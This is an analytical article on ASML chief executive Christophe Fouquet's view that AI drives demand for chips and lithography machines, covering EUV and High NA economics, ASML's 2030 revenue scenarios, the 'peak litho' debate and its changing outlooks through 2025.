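# Christophe Fouquet on AI as the main driver of demand for chips and lithography machines

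## How demand for AI chips becomes demand for lithography machines

Christophe Fouquet is the chief executive of ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines chipmakers use to print circuit patterns. He argues that artificial intelligence is the main source of growth for the chip industry and, through it, for ASML. In a July 2024 video (ASML, 2024), released three months after he took the job, he credited AI with "most of the industry recovery and growth". In an April 2026 interview (ASML, 2026), he said the industry's growth was "still very much driven by investments in AI infrastructure".

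Fouquet trained in physics in Grenoble. According to the Milken Institute's *Christophe Fouquet*, he held product and marketing posts at two American equipment makers, Applied Materials and KLA Tencor, before he joined ASML in 2008. He became chief executive on 25 April 2024, according to Middleton (2024) in *Introducing Christophe Fouquet, ASML's new CEO*. He is well placed to judge demand because chipmakers tell ASML about their expansion plans well in advance, but he also has a stake in the answer because ASML's share price depends partly on whether investors believe that AI demand will last.

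### What ASML sells

Chipmakers build chips one layer at a time on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. For each layer, a factory deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive resist, uses light to project a circuit pattern onto the resist, develops the resist, and etches away the material that the resist no longer covers. The projection step is called lithography. The whole process can take up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report.

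The smallest feature that a machine can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of that feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers refinements in the process. A chipmaker that wants finer patterns needs a machine with a shorter wavelength or a larger NA, and ASML sells both kinds.

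Deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV) is the older method. ASML's DUV machines use wavelengths from 193 to 365 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and still print most of the layers in a chip. The sharpest are immersion machines, which use a film of water between lens and wafer to increase the aperture. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses a wavelength of about 13 nanometres and prints the finest layers of the most advanced chips. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. They cost about $250 million each, according to Wang in *ASML executives bet on chip demand strength past 2025*.

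A factory using DUV has to split a very fine layer into several coarser patterns and print them one after another, while a factory using EUV can often print the same layer in one pass. Each pass of a wafer through an EUV machine is called an EUV exposure, and an advanced chip needs many of them.

High NA is the newer kind of EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. By the formula, the larger aperture shrinks the smallest feature to 60% of its former width, so about 2.8 times as many fit in the same area. This matches the "almost three times" increase in transistor density that Fouquet promised in his July 2024 video.

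ASML also earns money from machines it has already sold. Servicing and upgrading them, which it calls installed base management, brought in €8.2 billion of the €32.7 billion in sales it reported for 2025.

### From a cloud company's budget to a machine order

Demand starts with cloud companies and AI developers, which buy AI servers for their data centres. Each server combines processors with a large amount of memory. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, owns no chip factories, so it orders from a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The memory is DRAM, a computer's working memory, and much of it is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. Intel both designs and manufactures processors. All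 five manufacturers use ASML's EUV lithography machines, as does Rapidus in Japan. Nvidia and the cloud companies do not buy lithography machines themselves.

An AI developer is therefore three steps away from ASML in the supply chain, or two where a cloud company designs its own processors, as Google does. ASML gets an order for a new machine only when a chip manufacturer decides to add capacity.

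A chipmaker with idle machines can make more AI chips without ordering anything from ASML. In the same July 2024 video in which he credited AI with most of the industry's growth, Fouquet expected ASML's sales to makers of logic chips (processors) to fall slightly that year, because those customers were still putting to use the capacity they had added in 2023.

Two years later, the machines were running at full capacity. In a July 2026 interview from ASML (2026), Fouquet said that strong end markets had led chipmakers to raise their capital spending and bring their plans forward, which created a need for more machines. He added that chipmakers were getting long-term agreements with their own customers. A chipmaker pays for a factory well before the factory earns anything, and it bears the loss if AI demand falls in the meantime. A firm agreement moves part of that loss to the customer, but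 Fouquet did not give the terms that determine how much.

Some of the demand reaches ASML sooner, as orders for upgrades to existing machines. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, said in the same interview that many upgrades are now mostly software. They take little machine time and raise a factory's output immediately, so a chipmaker short of capacity will buy them while it waits for new machines.

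Some of the money that AI companies spend on chips pays for higher prices rather than more wafers. The chip market grew by more than 20% in 2025, but by the end of that year memory prices had also risen to levels ASML had not seen in at least a decade. If the price of a memory chip doubles, the manufacturer can double its revenue without putting more wafers through its lithography machines. Higher prices also give the manufacturer a reason to expand and the cash to do it, so ASML may benefit later. Growth in AI spending is therefore a poor guide to how many machines ASML will sell in the same year.

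Not every order for lithography machines results from demand for AI. Chipmakers also build factories because governments subsidise them or because they want to take business from a rival. ASML's sales outside EUV in 2025 depended mainly on Chinese makers of mainstream chips.

### More wafers, more exposures, faster machines

When a manufacturer does expand for AI, it needs more lithography for two reasons. The first is that it has to process more wafers. The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. AI servers raise this number for processors and, even more visibly, for memory. *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, 2024), a presentation by ASML's head of marketing, shows the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) attached to one Nvidia processor increasing from 80 gigabytes in the Ampere generation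 to 288 in Blackwell Ultra.

The other reason is that each wafer needs more EUV exposures. Most AI chips are made with the most advanced manufacturing processes. ASML uses the term advanced logic for processor chips from the 7-nanometre generation and below, and each new generation tends to have more layers that only EUV can print economically. The number of EUV layers in DRAM is also rising, from a lower base. This raises lithography intensity, the share of a chip factory's equipment spending that goes to lithography. In the slides that accompany ASML's *Form 6-K* (2024), a filing with the US securities regulator, Fouquet said he expected demand to shift towards advanced logic and DRAM, and both to need more critical exposures.

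Faster machines work against this. If one machine can expose more wafers in an hour, a factory needs fewer machines for the same work.

A hypothetical factory shows how the three effects combine. It starts 100,000 wafers a month, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, for a total of 2 million exposures a month. ASML's main EUV machine, the NXE:3800E, reached its full specification of 220 wafers an hour in 2025. A machine in use 80% of the time runs for 576 hours in a 30-day month and completes about 127,000 exposures, so the factory needs about 16 machines.

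| Case | Wafer starts per month | EUV exposures per wafer | Wafers per hour | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 20 | 220 | about 16 |
| More exposures | 100,000 | 25 | 220 | about 20 |
| More wafers as well | 150,000 | 25 | 220 | about 30 |
| Machines 40% faster as well | 150,000 | 25 | 308 | about 21 |

The two sources of demand multiply. If chipmakers process 50% more wafers and each wafer needs 25% more exposures, the total number of exposures rises by 88%. If lithography machines also become 40% faster, chipmakers need about a third more of them.

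The example's inputs are plausible, although its factory is huge, given that Harchandani put world demand for advanced logic in 2025 at about 700,000 wafer starts a month. Twenty exposures is close to ASML's estimate for an advanced logic wafer in 2025, and 25 is the low end of its range for 2030. The NXE:3800E's predecessor processed about 160 wafers an hour. In April 2026 Fouquet said that ASML had raised the current model from 220 to 230, that the next would do 260, and that he expected 330 by 2031. A machine that processed 330 would be 50% faster than the one in the example, which would completely offset the extra wafers.

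High NA can also reduce the number of exposures. Chipmakers have told ASML that on some layers one High NA mask (the plate that carries the pattern) can replace three ordinary EUV masks. Harchandani's presentation uses a more cautious ratio of one High NA exposure for two ordinary ones. If the factory with 100,000 wafers and 25 exposures replaced ten of those exposures with five High NA exposures, on machines that do 175 wafers an hour, it would need about 12 ordinary machines and five High NA machines, or 17 instead of 20.

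ASML's machine sales in any year depend on how many machines chip factories add. A factory orders 14 machines to grow from 16 to 30. If demand for its chips then stays at the new level, it orders almost none, because lithography machines rarely wear out. About 95% of those that ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. AI demand therefore has to keep growing for ASML's machine sales to hold steady, unless each wafer needs more exposures or other customers order more machines.

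Upgrading old machines also reduces the number of new ones the factory needs. It needs about ten of the faster model if its 16 old machines stay at their old speed, but only about five if it can upgrade them to the new speed. ASML then earns revenue from the upgrades instead of from selling the additional machines.

Fouquet does not treat faster machines as a threat to demand. In the ASML annual report, he said that lower cost per exposure, which comes partly from higher productivity, had persuaded DRAM makers to use more EUV in 2025. On that account, a faster machine means fewer machines are needed for the same work, but it also leads factories to use EUV for work they used to do with DUV. This is plausible, but how far the added work offsets the reduced need for machines depends on how many layers chipmakers still have to move to EUV. Some of that added work also replaces work done on DUV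 machines, which ASML sells too.

### Orders, forecasts and scenarios

Years can pass between a chipmaker's plan and a sale by ASML. In October 2026, some customers were already expressing interest in machines for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist (2026) pointed out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that such interest is not a completed sale.

ASML's bookings are the new orders it receives in a period, and its backlog is all the orders it has not yet delivered. In the second quarter of 2024, it took €5.6 billion in bookings, made €6.2 billion in sales and ended with a backlog of about €39 billion, roughly a year and a half of sales at that pace. Bookings signal demand earlier than sales do, but less reliably, since customers can cancel or postpone orders.

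In October 2026, ASML forecast sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion for the following quarter. For longer periods, it often gives growth as a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the steady yearly rate that would lead from the first figure to the last. Chip industry sales had a CAGR of 7% from 2014 to 2024, so they nearly doubled.

At its investor day in November 2024, ASML presented low, moderate and high scenarios for 2030, with annual revenue ranging from €44 billion to €60 billion. Its model follows the same chain as the orders do, starting with sales of chips for servers, phones, cars and other products. It converts those sales into wafers and the wafers into spending on lithography, then estimates ASML's share of that spending and adds revenue from service and upgrades. An error in an early assumption, such as how many AI servers the world will buy, carries through every later step.

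## The October 2024 sales warning and the 2030 revenue scenarios

A month before ASML presented those scenarios, it lowered its forecast for 2025. On 15 October 2024, ASML (2024) reported third-quarter bookings of €2.6 billion, less than half the previous quarter's €5.6 billion. Analysts had expected about €5.4 billion, according to a Bloomberg report on SemiWiki, and the shares fell 16%, their steepest drop since 1998.

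ASML now expected sales of €30 billion to €35 billion in 2025, compared with the €30 billion to €40 billion it had forecast at an investor day in November 2022. In July, management had still promised "a strong year", as van Gerven (2024) noted in *ASML CEO*, an article for the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips.

In a video interview from ASML (2024), Dassen gave two main reasons for the cut. ASML would ship fewer than 50 ordinary EUV machines in 2025, far fewer than it had planned, and China's share of sales would fall to around 20%. According to Bloomberg's *ASML Maintains Bullish 2030 Outlook on AI-Driven Demand*, Chinese customers had bought €2.79 billion of equipment in the third quarter, nearly half of ASML's machine sales. Dassen attributed the expected fall in China to a shrinking backlog of Chinese orders and talk of tighter export controls, so it had little to do with AI.

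The missing EUV orders are harder to reconcile with an AI boom. On the next day's investor call (ASML, 2024), Fouquet said that demand for phones, PCs and cars was recovering slowly and that some makers of logic chips were delaying new factories. (Intel and Samsung were both struggling.) Memory makers were busy with AI, but they were mostly converting existing production lines to newer kinds of DRAM, including HBM, and adding little capacity.

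An analyst asked whether the delays came from weak demand or from chipmakers' own technical problems. Fouquet said it was both, and added that "without AI, the market would be very sad". AI accounted for much of the industry's growth, but in late 2024 the industry was not growing enough to keep ASML's order book full. Fouquet still expected the machine orders to follow, because AI demand "has to be fulfilled". ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion were close to the middle of the lowered range.

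### The "peak litho" thesis

Some investors drew a longer-term conclusion from the October results. The investor blog Fabricated Knowledge, which van Gerven quoted in *ASML puts peak litho rumors to rest*, wrote that "the decade of lithography is over" and that spending on lithography would now grow more slowly than spending on chip equipment as a whole, which would mean a fall in lithography intensity.

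This thesis, known as "peak litho", is compatible with an AI boom. Chipmakers could spend heavily on AI but put most of the extra money into other companies' equipment, such as machines that deposit films or package several chips together. An analyst from Goldman Sachs raised that possibility on the October call, and Fouquet put off answering until the investor day.

Some evidence supported this claim: the number of EUV layers in TSMC's processes had roughly levelled off after a steep rise. Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative*, an investor newsletter that sided with ASML, estimated that TSMC used EUV for 14 or 15 layers in its 5-nanometre process and about 25 in its first 3-nanometre process. TSMC then cut the number to 19 or 20 in a revised 3-nanometre process, and the newsletter expected 20 or more for the 2-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also wrote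 that ASML had consistently overstated lithography's share of equipment spending.

### Fouquet's case on 14 November

Fouquet opened the investor day by arguing that generative AI's computing needs were rising faster than Moore's law, as his slides in ASML's filing showed. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors in a chip package doubles about every two years.

AI developers can increase computing power faster than Moore's law by connecting more chips, but cost and electricity use rise with the number of chips. Fouquet's example was Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It has about 85,000 processors, cost about $500 million and draws 60 megawatts. He warned that energy use could limit the training of AI models unless the industry dealt with it.

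His remedy was smaller transistors, which generally use less power and fit in greater numbers on each wafer. ASML would contribute by making printing cheaper. Fouquet projected in his slides that one EUV exposure in 2030 would yield 2.5 times as many working transistors as in 2024, at a 30% lower cost before inflation. He therefore expected demand to shift towards advanced logic and DRAM.

Fouquet's best evidence was a change in what customers wanted. Three or four years earlier, he said, chipmakers had asked him who would need or could afford the 2-nanometre process (the name labels a generation of technology, and no part of the chip is that small). Now AI customers were "extremely eager" for 2-nanometre chips and would want the next generation too, because they saw no other way to reduce cost and power use. Van Gerven (2024) reported the remark in *ASML's 2030 sales forecast is built on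 shaky foundations*.

Fouquet disputed the peak-litho thesis, saying that neither logic nor DRAM makers had given up on shrinking. He expected them to keep replacing repeated DUV passes with single EUV exposures. This saves etching and deposition steps, so lithography takes a larger share of a factory's spending on the layer. Silicon Matter put the saving in HBM production at more than 100 of the 700 to 750 steps.

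But chipmakers can also make chips denser without printing finer patterns. All three paths Fouquet showed for DRAM involve bonding wafers together, and the most distant one stacks memory cells in more than a hundred layers. He argued that bonding would create new work for lithography, because the machines must correct for the distortion that bonding causes in the wafer. That work is a smaller and less certain business than printing finer layers.

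### From chip sales to EUV exposures

Harchandani expected world chip sales to grow 9% a year, from $679 billion in 2025 to $1,051 billion in 2030. He expected sales of chips for servers, data centres and storage to grow 18% a year, from $156 billion to $361 billion. This segment would account for $205 billion (55%) of the $372 billion increase, and its share of all chip sales would rise from 23% to 34%.

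Combined chip sales in the other six segments, which include phones, PCs and cars, grow by less than 6% a year. If server chip sales grew only that fast, total chip sales in 2030 would be about $896 billion, well short of the trillion dollars ASML forecast. Most of the growth in the server segment comes from AI servers. The number of servers rises by only 4% a year, but each AI server contains chips worth far more than those in a standard server.

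Fouquet's own slide gave a higher share for AI, "more than 40%" of chip sales in 2030, and Reuters' *ASML CEO says AI boom benefits the company* (2024) reported him as saying around 40%. His figure, which came from a February 2024 talk by Kevin Zhang of TSMC, includes AI in phones, PCs and other devices as well as in data centres, whereas Harchandani counted the chips in those devices under the devices themselves. Fouquet acknowledged on the same slide that the pace of AI's spread to consumer products was unknown, which makes his figure more speculative than Harchandani's.

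Chip sales rise by 55% over the five years, but wafer starts rise by only 35%. Almost half of the extra wafers are for mainstream logic, which does not need EUV. The table gives ASML's forecast, with wafer starts in millions a month.

| Type of chip | Wafer starts, 2025 | Wafer starts, 2030 | EUV exposures per wafer, 2025 | EUV exposures per wafer, 2030 | Yearly growth in EUV spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
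| Advanced logic | 0.7 | 1.7 | 19–21 | 25–30 | 10–20% |
| DRAM | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | 7–10 | 15–25% |
| Mainstream logic | 7.1 | 9.0 | – | – | – |
| NAND (flash storage) | 1.7 | 1.9 | – | – | – |
| Total | 11.2 | 15.1 | | | |

The exposure counts include High NA at Harchandani's two-for-one ratio. Multiplying wafers by the midpoint of each range gives total monthly EUV exposures, which rise from about 14 million to 47 million for advanced logic and from 8.5 million to 21 million for DRAM. The logic total grows about 27% a year, faster than spending, partly because the machines become more productive.

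AI matters most to the DRAM forecast. Harchandani estimated that AI servers alone could take up about 1 million DRAM wafers a month by 2030, or 40% of the total. Fouquet said at the investor day that AI was changing DRAM makers' plans more than logic makers' plans (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML Investor Day takeaways*).

The DRAM forecast also depends on how fast manufacturers can shrink their memory cells. ASML's central assumption is that the number of bits produced grows by 22% a year, reaching 2.7 times the starting level after five years. Monthly wafer output grows by less than half over the same period, so each wafer would have to hold about 1.8 times as many bits. Van Gerven cited an estimate by the website SemiAccurate that DRAM density now doubles only once a decade, which would mean only 1.4 times as many bits per wafer after five years. At that rate, manufacturers would need about 3.2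 million wafers a month, instead of 2.5 million, to make the same number of bits. Slower shrinking would therefore not necessarily hurt ASML, as long as customers still bought all those bits at a higher cost per bit.

### The low, moderate and high cases

Dassen (2024), in *Business model and capital allocation strategy*, completed the model by assuming that ASML would keep all of the EUV market, 90% of the immersion market and 65% of the market for older, dry DUV machines. He then added revenue from service and upgrades, which he expected to grow from about €6.2 billion in 2024 to between €11 billion and €13 billion. The three scenarios for 2030 follow, in billions of euros.

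| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Other machines, including measurement and inspection | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Installed base management | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 44 | 52 | 60 |
| Yearly growth from €28 billion in 2024 | 8% | 11% | 14% |

EUV accounts for €10 billion of the €16 billion between the low and high cases. The gap comes mainly from how fast the output of transistors and memory grows:

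| Yearly growth, 2025–2030 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in advanced logic | 28% | 36% |
| DRAM bits | 18% | 26% |
| NAND bits | 22% | 30% |

Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound over five years, so the output of advanced-logic transistors grows 3.4 times in the low case and 4.7 times in the high case. The number of EUV exposures per wafer also varies within the ranges given above.

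The low case assumes growth close to the pace of 2015 to 2023. It has DRAM output growing by 18% a year, the same rate as in that period, and advanced logic by 28%, slightly above the 26% that Fouquet's slides gave for all logic chips. Dassen's range therefore runs from roughly normal growth to very fast growth, and none of the three scenarios shows how a collapse in AI investment would affect ASML.

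The scenarios offer some evidence on the peak-litho dispute. Van Gerven calculated that ASML's machine sales would grow by 7% to 13.5% a year from 2024 to 2030. The research firm Yole expected spending on all chip equipment to grow by only 4.7% a year from 2023 to 2029. At those rates, lithography would gain share even in the low case. But the comparison combines ASML's own scenarios for its sales with an outside firm's forecast for the whole market, and Silicon Matter thought Yole's forecast was too low. If total equipment spending grew by 8% a year, lithography would lose a little share in the low case.

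Van Gerven himself saw some merit in the thesis if "peak" means slower growth. ASML's total sales grew 16.7% a year from 2014 to 2023. According to Dassen's slides, machine sales alone had grown 18% a year since 2014, faster than in even the high case. The investor day gave good reasons to doubt that lithography's share was about to shrink, but ASML was no longer promising to grow as fast as it had in the previous decade.

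### The same range as in 2022

ASML first published its 2030 revenue range in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two years later, after a boom in AI, it left the range unchanged, along with its expected gross margin of 56% to 60%. An analyst at Mizuho Securities said in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint that some investors had feared a cut. The shares rose by as much as 7% that day. Fouquet called himself "very, very bullish" about 2030 and described the October forecast as "a bit of a conservative view for 2025".

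The inputs to the model had changed a good deal. Harchandani showed the old and new forecasts of wafer demand side by side. For 2030, in millions of wafer starts a month, they were:

| Type of chip | Forecast made in 2022 | Forecast made in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, above 28 nanometres | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Logic, 28 nanometres and below | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| DRAM | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| NAND | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Total | 16.6 | 15.1 |

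Total demand was 9% lower than in the old forecast, and only the DRAM forecast had risen. ASML could keep its revenue range because a DRAM wafer needs EUV and a NAND wafer does not. Dassen listed AI as the reason for the higher DRAM forecast and also expected chipmakers to replace more multiple patterning with single EUV exposures. But he expected less benefit from competition between foundries and slightly lower demand for mainstream logic. Harchandani similarly wrote that faster growth in server chip sales offset "most of" the slowdown in other segments.

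In ASML's forecast, revenue from AI made up for revenue that other products no longer seemed likely to bring in, so the total for 2030 was no higher than the company had expected before the AI boom. This supports Fouquet's claim that AI is the main driver of growth, though partly because the other drivers had weakened.

The revisions also support some early criticism of the 2022 model. In the SemiAnalysis article *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, Patel and Ahmad (2022) found it odd that ASML expected DRAM wafer growth to slow after 2025. In 2024 ASML raised its forecast for annual growth in monthly DRAM wafer starts from 60,000 to 160,000.

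They objected even more strongly to the factory capacity that ASML expected chipmakers to build for reasons other than demand, such as national subsidies and rivalry between foundries. In the 2022 model, this surplus made up 20% of the capacity added between 2025 and 2030. In the 2024 model, it made up about 10%, or 85,000 of the 865,000 monthly wafer starts added each year. ASML had moved partway towards its critics on both points. The two changes had opposite effects on forecast revenue, so its range stayed the same. Offsetting errors of this size are plausible in a forecast eight years ahead, but they are a reason not to treat the unchanged range as proof that the forecast is accurate.

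### Whether AI is a reliable base

Two weeks after the investor day, van Gerven argued in his article on the forecast's "shaky foundations" that ASML had relied too heavily on one application. The company had lowered its expectations for most end markets and was counting on AI to compensate. He considered AI-driven sales "a rather unreliable source of revenue" for equipment makers in the medium term.

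At the investor day, ASML's executives argued that AI demand rests on a lasting need. Developers want cheaper computing that uses less power, and Fouquet said only finer chips can provide it. Harchandani also forecast that every other segment would keep growing, if slowly, and Dassen's revenue range was €16 billion wide, which left room for error. Fouquet had said on the October call that, as a further precaution, ASML would keep investing in buildings, which take years to complete, but hold back on staff and materials until it saw the orders.

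The precaution would limit ASML's losses in a downturn but not replace the missing sales. The argument from cost and power is also weaker than it looks, because it explains why AI companies prefer 2-nanometre chips to older ones but gives little indication of how many they will buy. Fouquet's own anecdote supports van Gerven. In it, chipmakers could not say who would pay for 2-nanometre chips before AI companies came along, which suggests that ASML would have few other customers for its most expensive machines if those companies cut their spending.

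## Doubts in 2025 about which customers and products would share in AI demand

By January 2025, Fouquet no longer described the weak parts of the chip market as slow to recover. At ASML's press conference on its 2024 results on 29 January, he said that he and Dassen used to look for the moment when "normal business" would return, but now thought they were seeing "a real shift". AI had changed which chipmakers needed more machines but had much less effect on what consumers bought. Most spending on AI chips went into data centres, and Fouquet could not say when phones, computers and cars would need such chips too.

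### Uneven gains among chipmakers

Fouquet said that some customers had done "extremely well" with AI, so well that they could not make enough chips, while others had done worse because they did not yet have much AI business. He named no companies. According to ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), the analyst C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald had said on the October 2024 investor call that two leading makers of logic chips were "floundering", and that this left TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron as the big EUV customers.

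The two were evidently Intel and Samsung. Van Gerven linked the delayed EUV orders to both companies, noting that Intel was making deep cuts and putting off factories and that Samsung had openly admitted concern about its ability to compete. Intel had secured all the High NA machines that ASML was due to make in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML only saw half of expected bookings in Q3 2024* (2024), while its foundry business ran up large losses. Buying the newest machines early had not brought it enough customers to fill its factories. Dassen said on the October call that more than two customers had delayed orders, so Intel and Samsung do not account for the whole shortfall.

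The split is visible in ASML's sales for 2024. In the *Financial performance* part of ASML's 2024 annual report, Dassen wrote that AI was "not benefiting all customers equally in the short term". Sales of machines for logic chips fell by €2.8 billion to €13.2 billion, while sales for memory rose by €2.6 billion to €8.6 billion, mainly because of the switch to newer DRAM for AI. Although AI was the industry's main source of growth that year, ASML sold 44 EUV machines, its most advanced type, down from 53 the year before, according to results slides from ASML (2025).

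An analyst from UBS had asked in October why the stronger chipmakers were not taking up the orders that the weaker ones had put off. Fouquet answered that this had perhaps "not played out fully yet". Part of the explanation came on an investor call in January (ASML, 2025), when executives said that they and their customers were looking for more clean-room space, the dust-free factory floor where the machines stand. A chipmaker cannot install another machine without a finished building to put it in, however strong the demand for its chips.

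A few strong buyers may also order fewer machines than several competing ones would, even when the demand for chips is the same. Suppose that the world needs the output of 100 machines, and that three foundries build for the 50%, 40% and 30% shares they hope to win. Together they order 120 machines. If two of them give up, the third needs only 100. It can add them gradually, because its customers have no other supplier, and it can move capacity from one customer's chips to another's instead of leaving machines idle. Harchandani similarly warned, in the investor-day slides that ASML filed in November 2024, that chipmakers fighting for market share could build too much capacity for a time.

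But these extra orders partly replace later ones, since the foundries that lose have idle machines and stop buying. The effect is also modest. In Harchandani's forecast, rivalry, subsidies and the wish for secure supply together account for only about a tenth of the capacity that chipmakers add. The loss of a competing foundry therefore affects the timing of ASML's orders more than their total over a decade.

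Muse also raised the worry that a dominant buyer could push down prices. Fouquet replied that ASML's priority was to meet its customers' total demand, and that the balance between customers had shifted "back and forth" before. ASML also has some protection as the only maker of EUV machines.

ASML built this uncertainty into its forecast for 2025. On the January call, Fouquet said sales could approach the top of the range if AI demand stayed strong and customers were able to add capacity. New customer delays or export controls could push sales towards the bottom. Sales for the year were near the middle of the range.

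### Products beyond the data centre

Fouquet said in January that ASML remained "a bit cautious" about the long term. He gave a reason he had already acknowledged at the investor day, that the pace of AI's spread to consumer products was "still unknown". He could see everyone investing in AI but not how the investment would turn into products, or when people would start buying phones, computers and cars with AI in them. In ASML's annual report, he said that AI had so far mainly affected sales of very advanced servers. He was sure that more would come, but said "we don't know exactly in what form, or when and how".

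Fouquet thought it was important for AI to spread beyond servers, which are expensive but contain a small share of the world's chips. If it didn't, he said, companies would be spending money to develop models without the applications that earn a return on it. He expected demand for ASML's machines to come more from the use of AI than from research on it, with AI chips going into phones, cars, robots and industrial equipment, most probably in the second half of the decade. Those chips would have to cost a fraction of what a cloud company can pay.

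ASML's own forecast relied much less on consumer products than these remarks suggest. Harchandani expected chip sales to grow by only 5% a year for smartphones and 4% for personal computers. Together they made up only 17% of the increase he forecast between 2025 and 2030, far less than servers and data centres. Most of that growth could still happen if AI phones failed to sell. Many paying uses for AI need no special chip in the phone, since an app can send its work to a data centre. ASML would suffer far more if cloud companies found no paying uses for AI, because they would then stop buying servers.

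One analyst on the January call doubted that even the shift to servers meant much for ASML's customers. Harchandani's figures count what chip vendors such as Nvidia charge, and vendors that use a foundry to make their chips keep much of that money. The analyst said the gap between vendors' and manufacturers' sales was widest in smartphones and data centres, so a forecast with more data-centre sales "optically looks great" but might change little for the companies that buy machines. ASML's executives offered to discuss it after the call. The objection to the chip-sales forecast is fair, but it is weaker against the wafer forecast, which measures silicon rather than money.

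Other products were adding little to demand. The executives said that the recovery in phones was "nothing spectacular", and Dassen told the press conference that the switch to electric cars was slower than expected in much of the world. He was more hopeful about driver-assistance systems, though he thought they would depend heavily on regulation. Asked whether AI could make up for weak iPhone sales, the executives replied that the first 2-nanometre factories would not make chips only for AI. That somewhat weakens the case that ASML would have few buyers for its best machines without AI, since phone makers want 2-nanometre chips too.

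### The DeepSeek scare

Two days before the press conference, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors. It seemed to rival the leading American models at a much lower cost, and many investors concluded that AI developers might not need so many chips. ASML lost more than $20 billion in market value in a day, according to a Bloomberg reporter who asked Fouquet whether the reaction was overblown.

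Fouquet said he was no expert on AI models and would not judge DeepSeek's. He returned to cost, a theme of his at the investor day. Anything that made AI cheaper would help it spread, he said, which was good for ASML in the long run. In the chip industry, he said, "any innovation that has ever reduced cost always created more volume". He also told the journalists to expect more newcomers like DeepSeek, because the opportunity was so large.

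Toby Sterling of Reuters asked whether this was logical, suggesting that if lower prices and huge demand for AI chips were both good, perhaps it was "a wash" for ASML. Dassen answered that demand for technology had always been very sensitive to price, so when costs fell, sales rose by more than enough to compensate.

Whether that holds for AI depends on two numbers: how far the cost of each use falls, and how much use grows in response. Suppose a better model needs 90% less computing for each task:

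- If people use AI 20 times as much, the demand for computing doubles (0.1 × 20 = 2).
- If they use it only five times as much, the demand halves (0.1 × 5 = 0.5).

Sterling's "wash" is the middle case, in which use grows exactly tenfold. Fouquet and Dassen predicted that use would grow more than that, and cited the chip industry's history as evidence.

The history of Moore's law is relevant, but it does not fit DeepSeek very well. Chips became cheaper because manufacturers printed smaller transistors, which required better lithography machines of the kind ASML sold. DeepSeek cut costs mainly through software, which requires nothing from ASML, so ASML gains only if lower costs increase use enough. "Always" is also too strong for a claim about the future, particularly as use may take years to catch up with a sudden fall in cost.

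Later events supported Fouquet's view more than that of the investors who sold. The chip market grew strongly in 2025, and AI companies kept building data centres. This is consistent with his prediction but does not prove it, because developers were also spending more on larger models and might have done so even if DeepSeek had not made AI cheaper.

### A year of changing outlooks

ASML changed what it said about 2026 three times during 2025, not always in the same direction as its orders. The table shows the bookings in each release, in billions of euros.

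| Date of release | Bookings in the previous quarter | Of which EUV | Outlook for sales in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 7.1 | 3.0 | Potential growth |
| April 2025 | 3.9 | 1.2 | Growth expected |
| July 2025 | 5.5 | 2.3 | Growth not confirmed |
| October 2025 | 5.4 | 3.6 | No lower than in 2025 |

In the April release from ASML (2025), Fouquet said that conversations with customers supported his expectation of growth in both 2025 and 2026, but that new tariffs had made the economy less certain. The United States had announced sweeping import duties two weeks earlier. According to The Standard's *ASML warns tariffs cloud outlook for 2025 and 2026*, Dassen described four ways tariffs could affect ASML, including duties on machines shipped to the United States and on parts and materials that ASML imports there.

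ASML widened its forecast for the next quarter's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, to between 50% and 53% because of the tariffs. The actual margin was 53.7%, and sales reached the top of the forecast range. ASML could evidently bear the direct cost of tariffs in that quarter, although its margin also depends on which machines it sells.

The July release from ASML (2025) reported stronger orders than April's and a firmer 2025 forecast of about 15% sales growth. But Fouquet had become less confident about 2026. He said AI customers' "fundamentals remain strong", but economic and geopolitical uncertainty was increasing. ASML was still preparing for growth in 2026, but "we cannot confirm it at this stage", as quoted in Silicon Canals' *ASML hits top end of Q2* (2025). ASML's shares closed 11.4% lower that day even though quarterly sales had beaten analysts' estimates,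 according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip gear provider ASML shares drop 11% on cautious 2026 growth outlook* (2025).

Fouquet blamed the wider economy, but weak orders were another reason for caution. In January, Dassen had agreed with an analyst that ASML should receive good EUV orders in the first half of 2025 if customers were to have their machines in time for 2026. EUV orders in those six months came to €3.5 billion, less than half of ASML's €8.3 billion in EUV sales for all of 2024. ASML had a backlog of about €36 billion, so weak orders did not mean that sales would fall. But they did show that, despite strong AI demand, not enough chipmakers had yet committed to new EUV capacity.

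In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French AI developer, for a stake of about 11%. The sum is small compared with ASML's yearly sales, but it means that the executives predicting growth in AI demand work for a company with a direct financial interest in the success of AI developers.

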